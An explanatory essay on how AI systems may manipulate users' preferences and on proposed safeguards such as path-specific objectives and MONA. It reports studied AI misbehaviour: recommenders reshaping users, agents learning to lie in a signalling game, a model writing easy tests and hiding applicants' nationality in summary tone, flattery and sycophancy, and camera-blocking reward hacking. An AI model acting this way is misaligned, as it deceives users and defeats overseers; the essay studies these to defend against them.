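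Lock-in can also stop people from trying new things. Carroll and colleagues imagine this happening in *Overcooked*, a video game in which a person and a robot cook together. The player at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but doing any task makes them like it more. If they put an onion in a pot, they would begin to enjoy onions and spend less time on deliveries. A robot that maximises the player's initial evaluation therefore has an incentive to block their way to the pot. A robot that maximises the player's evaluation at each moment instead has an incentive to change what they enjoy. Each dish needs three onions but only one delivery, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy, and the robot gains by blocking the plates until the player gives up on deliveries and comes to enjoy onions.

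A therapy chatbot could do similar harm through conversation alone. If it learned what its user, Charlie, wanted while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

### Derek the poet

An AI that helps a person get what they initially value can cause them to stop valuing it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would find that he disliked the life.

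If Derek's initial ambition is the standard, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. As a poet he rates every step at −10, but these ratings don't count. He could be even more miserable, with far lower ratings, and the same behavior would still be optimal by that standard.

Because the assistant is scored by Derek's initial evaluation, it gains nothing from changing his preferences. It therefore has no control incentive on them, meaning that no causal path runs through them to its score. They still change, as a side effect of the thing he asked for. Carroll and colleagues deliberately use a broader definition, on which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. Derek's assistant has such an incentive by that definition.

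The other rules lead to different outcomes for Derek. If his rating at each moment counts, the assistant leaves him alone, and he never becomes a poet. If his final rating counts, the best plan is for the assistant to push him to be a poet at every step but the last and then stop. He then goes back to longing to be a poet, and approves of the years he spent as one, though he hated them at the time.

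### The judgement of an idealised self

If neither the earlier nor the later person is a reliable judge, designers might look for a better one. In what Carroll and colleagues call a *privileged* evaluation, the designers choose one cognitive state, $\theta^*$, and use its ratings throughout. It might be the person on a good day, or an idealised version of them who may never exist. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should serve what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. The philosopher Roderick Firth had earlier described an omniscient "ideal observer".

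Nobody can put a person into such a state and ask them. The alternative is to infer the ideal answers from the person's real ones by correcting for their mistakes, which requires a model of human error. Carroll and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and a co-author that, in general, people's behaviour can't reveal both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose.

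Economists have for some time had a similar test for *nudges*, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any option, for example by putting the healthy dishes at the top of a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) specifies that the judge is the person after the nudge, with all the relevant evidence, as much time as they need, and free of their irrational habits of thought.

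Pettigrew then shows that your ideal self's verdict depends on what counts as irrational. Suppose you pay £140 a month into your pension and a nudge would get you to pay £200. You would rather have the money now, because you care much less about yourself in old age. Your ideal self approves of the nudge if that preference is a bias, which it would lack, but objects if the preference is reasonable, since it would share it. Theorists disagree about which it is, so the designer has to take a side before the test can give an answer. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, makes the more basic objection that behavioural economics suggests people have no stable ranking of their options, so there may be no underlying ranking to recover by correcting their errors.

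People can also feel that they differ from who they would like to be. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI rewrote people's accounts of their situations more positively. The new versions came closer to participants' ideal selves, and one participant saw in them someone they might become. But participants' ratings of how well the text represented their current self fell by an average of 1.29 points on a 1-to-5 scale. An AI that served only the ideal self would have counted the new versions as an improvement, whether or not participants still recognised themselves in them.

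A privileged evaluation works well if the designers choose a good one, and sometimes the choice is easy. Most people would choose natural Bob, but they would do so because of their views about conspiracy theories. Nothing in the model marks him as the better judge. Choosing well also doesn't guarantee that the person will stay close to the chosen ideal. For example, even if Derek's ambitious self is privileged, the assistant still turns him into someone else.

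### The same numbers with a kinder story

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone, which she rates at 10, or nudge her to work out, which she rates at −100. The nudge gives her energy, and she then rates further nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. When energised, she even wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

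In Diana's case, many people side with the converted self. Tired Diana, like natural Bob, is the self before the influence, but energised Diana can seem closer to who she really is. The case isn't clear-cut, because Diana may have good reasons to want to be left in peace, and a trainer that ignores them is paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues mark nudging her as hard to assess. Still, few people feel the same way about her trainer as about Bob's AI.

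If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, no general formula that uses only states, actions, probabilities and ratings can give both answers, because these inputs are the same in both cases. If an AI starts at random in one of the two stories, any single rule for adding up the ratings will make it act wrongly in one of them.

Carroll and colleagues accept that a model could in principle distinguish the two cases if it included the fact that Bob's new beliefs are false, or that Diana could tell the trainer to stop. But they doubt that designers could collect every morally relevant fact about every situation, especially in the form of ratings, and they think real systems could easily learn similar numbers for cases that people judge very differently. On social media, for example, almost every post influences someone's hobbies, travel plans or politics a little, and nobody could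 write a separate rule for each.

So we can't tell from the ratings before and after a change whether it was legitimate, as people who think legitimacy depends on how the change came about would expect. Collecting more accurate ratings therefore won't settle which ones to use. The problem remains even if the AI knows all of the person's possible evaluations and how each arises, as Carroll and colleagues assume throughout.

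The paper's four other objectives limit the AI by comparing its effects with what would happen if it did nothing, or by shortening its planning horizon, but they also have drawbacks.

### What philosophers say about changing selves

People face the same problem without any AI when they make a choice that will change what they value. Parfit discussed two views of how they should choose. On the *present-aim theory*, you should do what best serves your aims now. On the *self-interest theory*, you should do what is best for you in the long run, even if you don't want it now. Carroll and colleagues liken the present-aim theory to judging by the initial evaluation. But people who follow their present aims can turn back when those aims change, while an AI with a fixed initial evaluation would carry on. The self-interest theory leaves open which of your selves decides what is best for you in the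 long run. Parfit doubted that anyone could assess a life from outside time, because people make every assessment at a particular moment.

Pettigrew's main example is someone who has no children and doesn't want any. They value their friendships, their volunteering and the money they can give away. They know from talking to parents that if they adopted a child, they would come to love the child and prefer that life. Suppose the government nudges them into adopting. Afterwards they are glad, so the nudge passes the test of leaving them better off as judged by themselves. Yet the government has pushed them towards something they didn't want, knowing that adopting would make them want it.

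The fact that someone will be glad of a choice afterwards can be a bad reason to make it, even when the gladness is sincere. In a case that Pettigrew adapts from Elizabeth Harman, Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. A child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and would not exchange them for the different child she would have had later. She will then be glad she didn't wait, but waiting is still the right choice.

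A natural fix is to require that people approve both before and after the change. The reluctant parent and Deborah would both say no beforehand, so the new test gives the right answer about them. Pettigrew does not think this fix is enough, and Derek's plan shows one way it can fail. Derek wants to be a poet at the start, and the assistant makes sure he approves at the end, so the plan passes even though he is an unhappy poet in between. The test would also rule out nudging Diana, because she objects beforehand.

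People's own judgement also can't settle some choices. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) distinguishes between kinds of nudges. Some help people get what they already want or overcome a lack of self-control. With others, people would be content with either outcome, or the nudge itself produces the later preference. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein apply this distinction to *transformative experiences*, which change what a person values. The reluctant parent may be equally happy with or without a child. Paul and Sunstein suggest that comparing welfare directly might settle such cases, but they acknowledge serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared.

 

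Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, offers a more general answer. Pettigrew wrote the book after a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child, and proposes that you treat yourself as a group of selves with different values and choose by a weighted average of what they want. In Bob's case, let natural Bob have weight $w$ and converted Bob $1-w$. Each step then scores

$$10w - 100(1-w) \quad \text{if the AI does nothing,}$$
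$$-100w + 100(1-w) \quad \text{if it shows him conspiracy theories.}$$

Doing nothing scores higher than converting Bob only if $w$ is above about 0.65. With equal weights, doing nothing scores −45 and converting him scores 0, so the AI converts him. Anyone who wants to protect Bob and nudge Diana has to give natural Bob more than 65% of the weight and tired Diana less, and the formula gives no reason for the difference.

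Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew makes progress but see two further difficulties. If people reset the weights at every decision, they may keep abandoning their plans. And natural Bob's ratings may already include his view of how much a happy conspiracy theorist's opinion should count, in which case weighting the ratings counts that view twice. Other philosophers are more pessimistic. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that people have no stable basis for making a decision rationally when it is big enough to change the self, because the decision changes that basis.

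### Governing how preferences form

*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that people have no fixed preferences for an AI to discover. People have several layers of preference at once, from passing wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. These layers change over a lifetime, and people form them partly through the tools and institutions they use. The paper criticizes the dynamic-reward model for ignoring these layers. Alice's craving and her resolution to be healthy are different kinds of preference, and she can have both at the same time.

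The proposal keeps a goal, the person's true wellbeing, which the AI can only estimate. It then limits how the AI may change the person in pursuit of that goal:

- **Inner coherence.** The AI must not create too much conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end, the person must not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** The AI may change preferences only so far and so fast, relative to a baseline.
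- **Epistemic integrity.** The AI must not make the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the AI is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The fourth limit can separate Bob from Diana. In symbols, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \leq \mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

where $b_t$ is a belief that affects the person's preferences and $\mathcal{E}$ measures its error. Conspiracy theories that leave Bob with falser beliefs break this rule, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. The limit works because it uses information that the ratings lack. It doesn't help with Derek or the reluctant parent, who need not believe anything false, and someone has to decide what counts as an error. The paper restricts the rule to factual matters and advises caution where the evidence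 is thin.

Two of the other limits can be undermined by the influence they are meant to restrain. Reflective endorsement relies on the final self's judgment, so Bob would easily pass it once converted. Inner coherence has a similar weakness. In the paper's example, someone works long hours to support their family but damages family life by doing so. An AI could restore coherence by helping them work less, but also by getting them to care less about their family, much as the dean's brainwashers settled Beth's conflicts. The limits are stronger together, since a change that large might exceed the bound on influence.

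*Constructive Alignment* presents the five limits as one possible set and leaves open how to measure the layers, where to set the thresholds and which baseline to use. It also acknowledges that protecting people's existing course of development is wrong when that course is harmful, as with addiction. An AI that helps someone stop drinking has to change what they want, possibly a great deal. Its designers must first decide that the person's wish to stop should count for more than their wish for another drink.

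## Path-specific objectives, which ignore gains made through the mental state

However designers choose a judge for a person who changes, they must still decide which changes are good. They could avoid much of that decision if the AI gained nothing by changing people. Farquhar and colleagues propose training an AI on an objective that excludes gains made through changes in people's preferences or beliefs. The designers don't have to specify which preferences are good, and they don't instruct the AI to preserve existing ones.

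### Delicate states and stable ones

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They give five reasons why a state can be hard to reward:

- No ethical ranking of its possible values exists, or it would be wrong to write one down, as it might be for political views.
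- A ranking exists, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it correctly.
- The designers can write the reward but can't enforce it. If the state is the program that computes the reward, an AI that rewrites the program can also delete the penalty for rewriting it.
- The law forbids the reward. A trading system that earned more for moving a market price could be guilty of market manipulation.
- The designers want to keep roles separate, much as a legal system may ask judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences.

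The first two reasons apply most directly to wellbeing and autonomy. Bob and Diana's ratings were identical, but most people judge their cases differently, which shows how hard it is to write the ranking down.

Removing the incentive makes the AI safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to affect it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it at random or even use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people manage to think for themselves even though many others try to influence them.

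### The objective

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a delicate state $Z$ and a robust state $S$, which is everything else. The AI's action affects both, and each affects the other a step later. An ordinary agent values an action by the total reward that follows, however the reward comes about. The path-specific objective values it by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

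Here $a$ is the action under evaluation, $\bar a$ is a default action, and $\pi$ is the policy the AI expects to follow afterwards. $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate state would have taken after the default action. The formula therefore gives the total reward in an imaginary world where the robust state responds to what the AI does, while the delicate state develops as if the AI had done the default thing. (Strictly, the objective is the difference between this total and the total under the default action. The second total is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.)

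The proof that this removes the control incentive has two parts. The first part deletes every arrow that runs into a later delicate state from an action or from the robust state. No directed path then leads from the AI's action to the delicate state, so by the graphical criterion the AI has no control incentive on it. The second part shows that an AI that maximises the formula behaves like an ordinary agent in this reduced graph. The standard definition of a path-specific effect keeps all the equations of the original model but uses default values for the inputs that the deleted arrows carried. The action could affect the delicate state $Z$ only through those arrows, so $Z$ takes its default course in the resulting model, as it does in the formula.

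A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example with numbers. A website lines up five posts, each with a link to the next. The user clicks a link to a cat post 50% of the time and a link to a panda post 40% of the time. But anyone who reads one panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every panda post after it. Five cat posts bring in an average of

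$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

clicks, and five panda posts bring in $5 \times 0.4 = 2$. A recommender that maximises clicks shows pandas. A path-specific recommender does the sum for pandas as if the user's opinion of them never changed, which gives only 0.66, so it shows cats.

### Choosing a baseline

Once the AI has taken some other action, nobody can observe how the delicate state would have developed under the default one. The designers have to estimate it, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

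- Pick a default policy that people trust and simulate how the person would change under it. This is the most principled way, but it needs a good simulator.
- Assume a natural drift. The designers might know, for example, that people tend to grow slightly fonder of the topics they already like best.
- Freeze the state, so that the AI plans as if the person will stay as they are now. This needs only a record of the current state, and it works if little would have changed anyway.

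Several earlier proposals are versions of these. *Agent Incentives* suggests learning a model of someone's preferences and then freezing it for recommenders, which is the third. Some methods that stop an AI from influencing how it learns its reward correspond to the first.

A frozen state resembles the reward lock-in that kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, except that the AI can record the state again before each decision. If Bob stops believing in conspiracy theories, the AI bases its next plan on his new state and has no reason to convert him back.

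However the estimate is made, it must not depend on anything the AI's action affects, or the incentive returns. It also shouldn't depend on the policy the AI is currently learning, because the usual guarantees that training settles on an answer would then fail. A forerunner of the proposal did depend on that policy. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's that uses the AI's own behaviour as the baseline. In Taylor's example, an AI can shut down at once, press its shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (which leads people to press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, the AI earns a point per paperclip. If someone does, it earns ten points if it shut down at once, five if it pressed the button, and nothing for the other two.

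Because the AI has to ignore its effect on the button, no single action is optimal. If it makes ten paperclips, people press the button, and shutting down would have been better. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making ten paperclips would have been better. The only stable answer is to choose between the two at random with equal probability. Choosing a default in advance avoids this circularity.

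### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long way, the ice cream melts before it arrives. A person is standing on the short way, beside a river, and the agent can barge them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
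| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed when calculating rewards. In that calculation, the person is still on the path after the barge, so the same plan earns 0. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it.

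A penalty of 11 for barging would also have worked here, because the ordinary agent's plan would then earn −1. The path-specific method is for harms for which nobody knows how to set such a penalty.

The researchers then made the agent take a random action one time in ten. Sometimes it knocked the person into the river by accident. It then took the short way, since the person was no longer on the path, and its average reward rose to 1.43. With the penalty for barging included, it averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. Farquhar and colleagues consider it an advantage in many cases that the agent adapts to changes it didn't set out to cause.

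The agent adapts without any concern for the person, though. Suppose it had a fourth action, pulling them out of the water. A rescue helps only by changing the person's position, which the objective holds fixed, so it would add no reward and the agent would go for its ice cream. Likewise, a recommender trained this way would have no incentive either to convert Bob to conspiracy theories or to help him out of them.

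A recommender with a path-specific objective would also have no incentive to keep a user's interests from changing. Ward, Everitt and colleagues write in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that path-specific objectives "don't try to influence", whereas penalties on influence "try not to". A recommender that is penalized when people change might try to stop someone from developing a new interest.

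### A recommender that changes its readers

The main experiment uses a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). A small neural network recommends articles to users of several types. Users who like what they see visit more often, and by assumption, everyone becomes more interested in whatever topic the network shows them. The network can therefore become more accurate either by learning what people like or by making them easier to predict.

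Krueger and colleagues studied when a recommender system improves its accuracy by changing its users. Each network in their simulation learned from one recommendation at a time, so its training gave it no incentive to change users for the sake of later accuracy. They then added *population-based training*, which trains several networks in parallel (20 in this case) and every ten steps replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A network that happens to have made its users more predictable scores well and is copied, even though no network planned ahead. In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommendations more accurate, and users' interests changed faster and further. Among networks with an accuracy above 60%, it also produced more change for the same level of accuracy.

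Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner collects the benefit of any change it causes. They first tested it on a simple game in which cooperating loses half a point now and earns a full point on the next step. The researchers rewarded the learners only for the current step and wanted them to defect. Ordinary training produced defectors, but population-based training often produced cooperators, which collected the delayed benefit. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, except in some small populations. It didn't work well in the recommender simulation.

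Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation 100 times with ten types of user and ten types of article. They made users' interests the delicate state. To choose which networks to copy, they now scored each one as if its users' interests had followed the baseline. They left users' loyalty in the robust state because they thought a service could fairly win loyalty by being good.

All three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the default policy did slightly better than the other two. The recommendations were about as accurate as before, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping also seemed to reduce drift at first, but only because it slowed learning. Later it made the networks more accurate, and the drift exceeded that of ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues point out that swapping returns a network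 to the same users every so often, so it weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies of the environment also become less alike over time, so they are a poor estimate of what would have happened to any particular user.

Even random recommendations caused some drift. The simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, so any recommender changes them. An accurate one changes them faster because it repeatedly shows them the same topics. The path-specific score removed only the extra drift that came from selecting networks for their effect on users.

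### Influence that nobody rewarded

The simulation was therefore unstable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. Real people might be unstable too. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content would also be radicalising. A recommender that ignores every gain from radicalising people would still show this content because it is interesting, and the user would still be radicalised. Ward and colleagues concede for similar reasons that path-specific objectives don't prevent echo chambers. They suggest combining these objectives with other methods, but warn that penalties on influence would bring back some of the bad incentives.

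A single case of harmless-looking behaviour with bad results can show that a state is unstable, but showing that a state is stable is much harder. The month-long companionship trial is not encouraging. Even people with the cold chatbots grew sadder about their conversations ending, though nobody had rewarded those chatbots for making people attached.

Armstrong and Gorman describe a worse failure, in which the AI keeps steering people as if it still had the incentive. In their example, a mobile game pairs new players with stronger opponents who carry expensive weapons. The new player loses, blames the cheaper weapon and buys the expensive one. To stop this, the designers have the AI predict purchases from the player's original opinion of the weapons instead of the opinion they form after losing.

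This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player knew at the start that the two were equally good, so the AI predicts that they will buy the cheap one whichever opponent they meet, and it gains nothing by matching them with an opponent who has the flashy one. If the flashy sword is replaced with an expensive mace, a player who loses to it changes their opinion of maces but also learns something about how to fight with one. The AI now has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned to use a mace but still thought maces were nothing special. It has never seen such a player, because the two changes always occur together in its data.

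The theory that opinions drive purchases and the theory that skills do fit the AI's data equally well. If the AI has settled on skills, replacing the player's opinion with the original one doesn't change its prediction, and it keeps sending in opponents with maces. More data might include a few players whose opinions didn't match their skills, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the mace is and buys it for its looks. The AI would then treat every player like that artist.

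One of the researchers behind the original proposal replied that the lack of a control incentive had never meant that the AI would leave a variable alone, since it can still affect the variable as a side effect. They had added "instrumental" to the term for this reason. Armstrong answered that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because the AI can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. The exchange matters for mental states because beliefs, moods and skills usually change together.

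### Effects that no experiment can measure

Designers generally can't settle such questions by experiment when a plan has more than one step. Suppose an assistant suggests an evening run. The run affects how well its user sleeps, and sleep affects how much work they get done the next day, both directly and through their mood. If mood is the delicate state, the assistant has to estimate how much the user would get done after the night's sleep that follows a run, but in the mood they would have had after a night's sleep without the run. Designers can't observe that combination in an experiment, because each person has only one of those two nights.

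Statisticians call sleep a *recanting witness* here, because it has to take one value on one path and a different value on another. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when experiments can reveal an effect along chosen paths. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates their result for graphs without hidden variables: the data identify the effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round but apply it correctly. In their general model, the robust state after the first action is a recanting witness, since it affects later rewards both directly and through the delicate state.

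One substitute that can be identified from data replaces the missing night with a random draw from the nights of similar people. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares this substitute with the true effect in 320 simulated settings across four scenarios. Depending on the scenario, the two had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases, and differed on which of two paths mattered more in 15% to 56%.

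The researchers deliberately chose difficult settings, with curved relationships and effects that helped some people and harmed others. In linear models without interactions, the substitute is exact, and if a path affects everyone in the same direction, the substitute gets that direction right. But the size of its error in other cases depends heavily on how one person's two nights would be related, which nobody can observe. People respond to advice, praise and news in opposite ways, so an AI that relied on the substitute could mistake a harmful action for a helpful one.

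In a simulator, the designers can set the mood to any value, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their experiments. They also argue that even a badly wrong estimate of the baseline doesn't restore the incentive. If the imputed mood doesn't depend on the action, the AI can't gain by changing the mood. A wrong estimate might lead it to give poor advice, but not to pursue a particular mood. As the mace example shows, this only holds if the AI's model keeps mood separate from everything else the action changes, and a model learned from data may not.

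The approach also requires a causal graph of the person, a way to observe their state, and a moral decision about which parts of that state are delicate. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post raises a practical problem for recommenders. The system would need an accurate picture of each user's original opinions, but it has only their clicks, most of which come after it has begun to influence them. Learning from only one post per user would avoid this but would discard most of the training data.

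### When the mental state is the goal

Unlike a recommender, an AI whose goal is a mental state can't raise its score by any other route. If the utility depends only on the delicate state, $\mathcal{U} = u(\mathbf{Z})$, the objective becomes

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a} = u(\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a})$$

The right-hand side no longer depends on the action $a$, so every action gets the same score and every policy is optimal, including one that does nothing and one that does harm. This removes the AI's incentive to manipulate the person, along with every other incentive.

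*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests a path-specific objective in a small game. One player knows a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to a second player, who bets on the number. The first player earns points only through the second player's bet. It usually does best when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more from a particular wrong bet. Without a safeguard, the first player learned to lie in those cases. With a path-specific objective that ignored its influence on the bet, it learned nothing, because nothing it did could change its score. The researchers note that the method stops an agent from teaching, persuading or coordinating with people, as well as from deceiving them.

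The method did work in their other game, where the agent had something else to gain. A soldier, who is either strong or weak, chooses whether to defend or retreat. An enemy sees this choice and then decides whether to attack. The soldier gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits their strength, which for a weak soldier is to retreat. A weak soldier who defends appears strong, avoids an attack and earns 2, while one who retreats is attacked and earns 1. Once the objective ignores any effect on the enemy's decision, only the point for retreating depends on the soldier's choice, so the weak soldier retreats and reveals their weakness.

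Designers whose goal is a mental state can still use the method if they ignore only some of the paths into the person's mind. Suppose a tutor's score is the student's understanding plus their confidence. The tutor can do nothing, explain the lesson or flatter the student. Explaining raises understanding from 2 to 5, which raises confidence from 2 to 3. Flattery raises confidence from 2 to 7 but leaves understanding at 2. The graph has three paths to the score: action → understanding, action → confidence, and action → understanding → confidence.

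| Which gains the objective counts | Do nothing | Explain | Flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| All except the direct path from action to confidence | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| None that pass through the student's mind | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Flattery scores highest under the plain objective. If the designers ignore only the direct path to confidence, the tutor gets no credit for compliments but still gets credit for confidence that comes from understanding, so explaining scores highest. If they ignore every path, all three actions score 4.

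Another advantage of the partial cut is that experiments could in principle measure it. Understanding always responds to what the tutor really did, and only the direct arrow into confidence carries the default action, so there is no recanting witness. If the designers ignored all changes in confidence, including those that come from understanding, explaining would still win with 5 + 2 = 7. But understanding would then be a recanting witness, because it would have to be 5 in its own term and 2 for its effect on confidence. Even the partial cut requires that nothing unmeasured, such as a cheerful temperament, affects both understanding and confidence.

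The same kind of cut can deal with false reports. If the score is a test or a rating, the designers can ignore any path from the AI's action to the score that bypasses the target state, and count only the path through that state. Macina and colleagues did something like this physically by hiding the tutor's words from the test. The tutors that had students repeat the answer got around this, because the path the researchers had kept also carried the repeated answer.

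This difficulty is general, and it also affects the tutor in the table. Suppose the tutor has a fourth option, threatening the student until they study, which also raises understanding to 5. The threat works through the same arrow as the explanation, from action to understanding, so no choice of paths in this graph can exclude the threat without also excluding the explanation.

The designers could draw a finer graph, with a path from action to fear to effort to understanding, and ignore that path too, but they would have to think of fear in advance, measure it and estimate how afraid the student would otherwise have been. They would also lose some good teaching, because a fair warning that the exam is next week also works through worry. Some differences never appear as separate paths. For example, a balanced selection of true facts and a slanted one both work because the student reads and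 believes them. Removing the arrow into understanding would stop the slanted lesson, but it would also leave the tutor with no incentive to teach, which is what Byrnes feared about an explainer that doesn't care what its listeners believe.

Sahbane and colleagues' own solution leaves the paths in place and forbids deception, defined as intentionally causing a false belief that the agent doesn't itself hold. Their *shield* checks each new policy for deception and keeps the last safe policy if the new one fails. In the number game, this produced the best honest policy, because the agent could still earn points by informing the other player. The check covered every possible situation, which is feasible in a game with so few, and it requires knowing which beliefs are false. It would allow the slanted lesson as long as the student ended up with no false beliefs.

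### Tests on language models

Published tests on language models have so far applied related ideas to variables other than a user's mind. *Resist and Update* (2026) applies them to a model's own answers under pressure, for example from a user who wants it to agree. The method compares the model's internal activity with what it would have been without the pressure. It then pushes the parts that carry the model's answer, confidence and caveats back towards their no-pressure state, while leaving the model free to respond to new evidence. The method worked in three model families and carried over to a test of sycophancy.

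In effect, the method blocks the path from pressure to answer while keeping the path from evidence to answer. This is possible because a developer can run a model twice on the same question, with and without the pressure. The researchers found that compressing the two runs into one lost some of the benefit. A person can't be run twice, so the corresponding baseline for a user's beliefs would have to come from a simulator or from other people.

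Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut paths through time. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to value an action by all the rewards that come after it, so it can gain by setting up an easy reward for later. A MONA agent learns each action from two numbers that it receives at once:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi \left( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \right)$$

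Here $s_i$ is the current state, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent has no control incentive on any later state or reward.

The researchers tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, using two two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered enough cases. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but easy for almost any program to pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on proper tests.

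In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, making the same finances seem healthy for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. The MONA model didn't learn to do this, and its decisions were about as good as possible without knowing nationality.

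For a chatbot, MONA would remove the reward for influencing the user gradually, such as by building up a dependence that raises next month's ratings, but it would still reward flattery. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say their method can't fix sycophancy, because one agreeable reply is enough to win approval. The agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval.

Unlike a complete path-specific cut, MONA still gives an AI something to aim for when the goal is a mental state. An overseer could read a tutor's proposed explanation, predict whether it will help the student, and base the tutor's reward on that prediction. The tutor would then gain from explanations that look helpful to the overseer, whatever their effect on the student's mind, as Chang and colleagues' tutor gained from lessons that looked good to a grader.

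The arrangement works only if the approval does not depend on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its success served as the approval. The model quickly learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. This requirement conflicts with Anderson and colleagues' plan to train chatbots on follow-up surveys, which report results. Without such surveys, designers have to rely on the overseer's foresight and accept its mistakes.

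A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), tried five ways of producing the approval in the original paper's grid world, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and get rewarded for two. When the approval came from a learned model, the agent didn't learn the task well enough, and it is unclear whether longer training would make it more capable or bring back the cheating. The follow-up also considers content recommendation, where it says the main difficulty is constructing an approval signal that captures "genuine user value" rather than engagement. An overseer who could give that signal would already know which effects on a user are good, and path-specific objectives were meant to spare designers from specifying that.

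## Limits on how much an AI may influence a person

A path-specific objective removes an AI's incentive to change a person's mental state, but the AI may still change it by accident. If that mental state is the whole goal, the AI also has nothing left to aim for. Other proposals keep the goal and limit how much the AI may change the person's mental state while pursuing it. To set such a limit, designers have to work out how much of a change the AI caused.

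### What would have happened without the AI

In their paper on the dynamic-reward model, Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI has an *inaction policy*, under which it does nothing at every step. The *natural reward evolution* is the set of courses the person's evaluations could take under inaction, with the probability of each. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

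$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state at step $t$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy.

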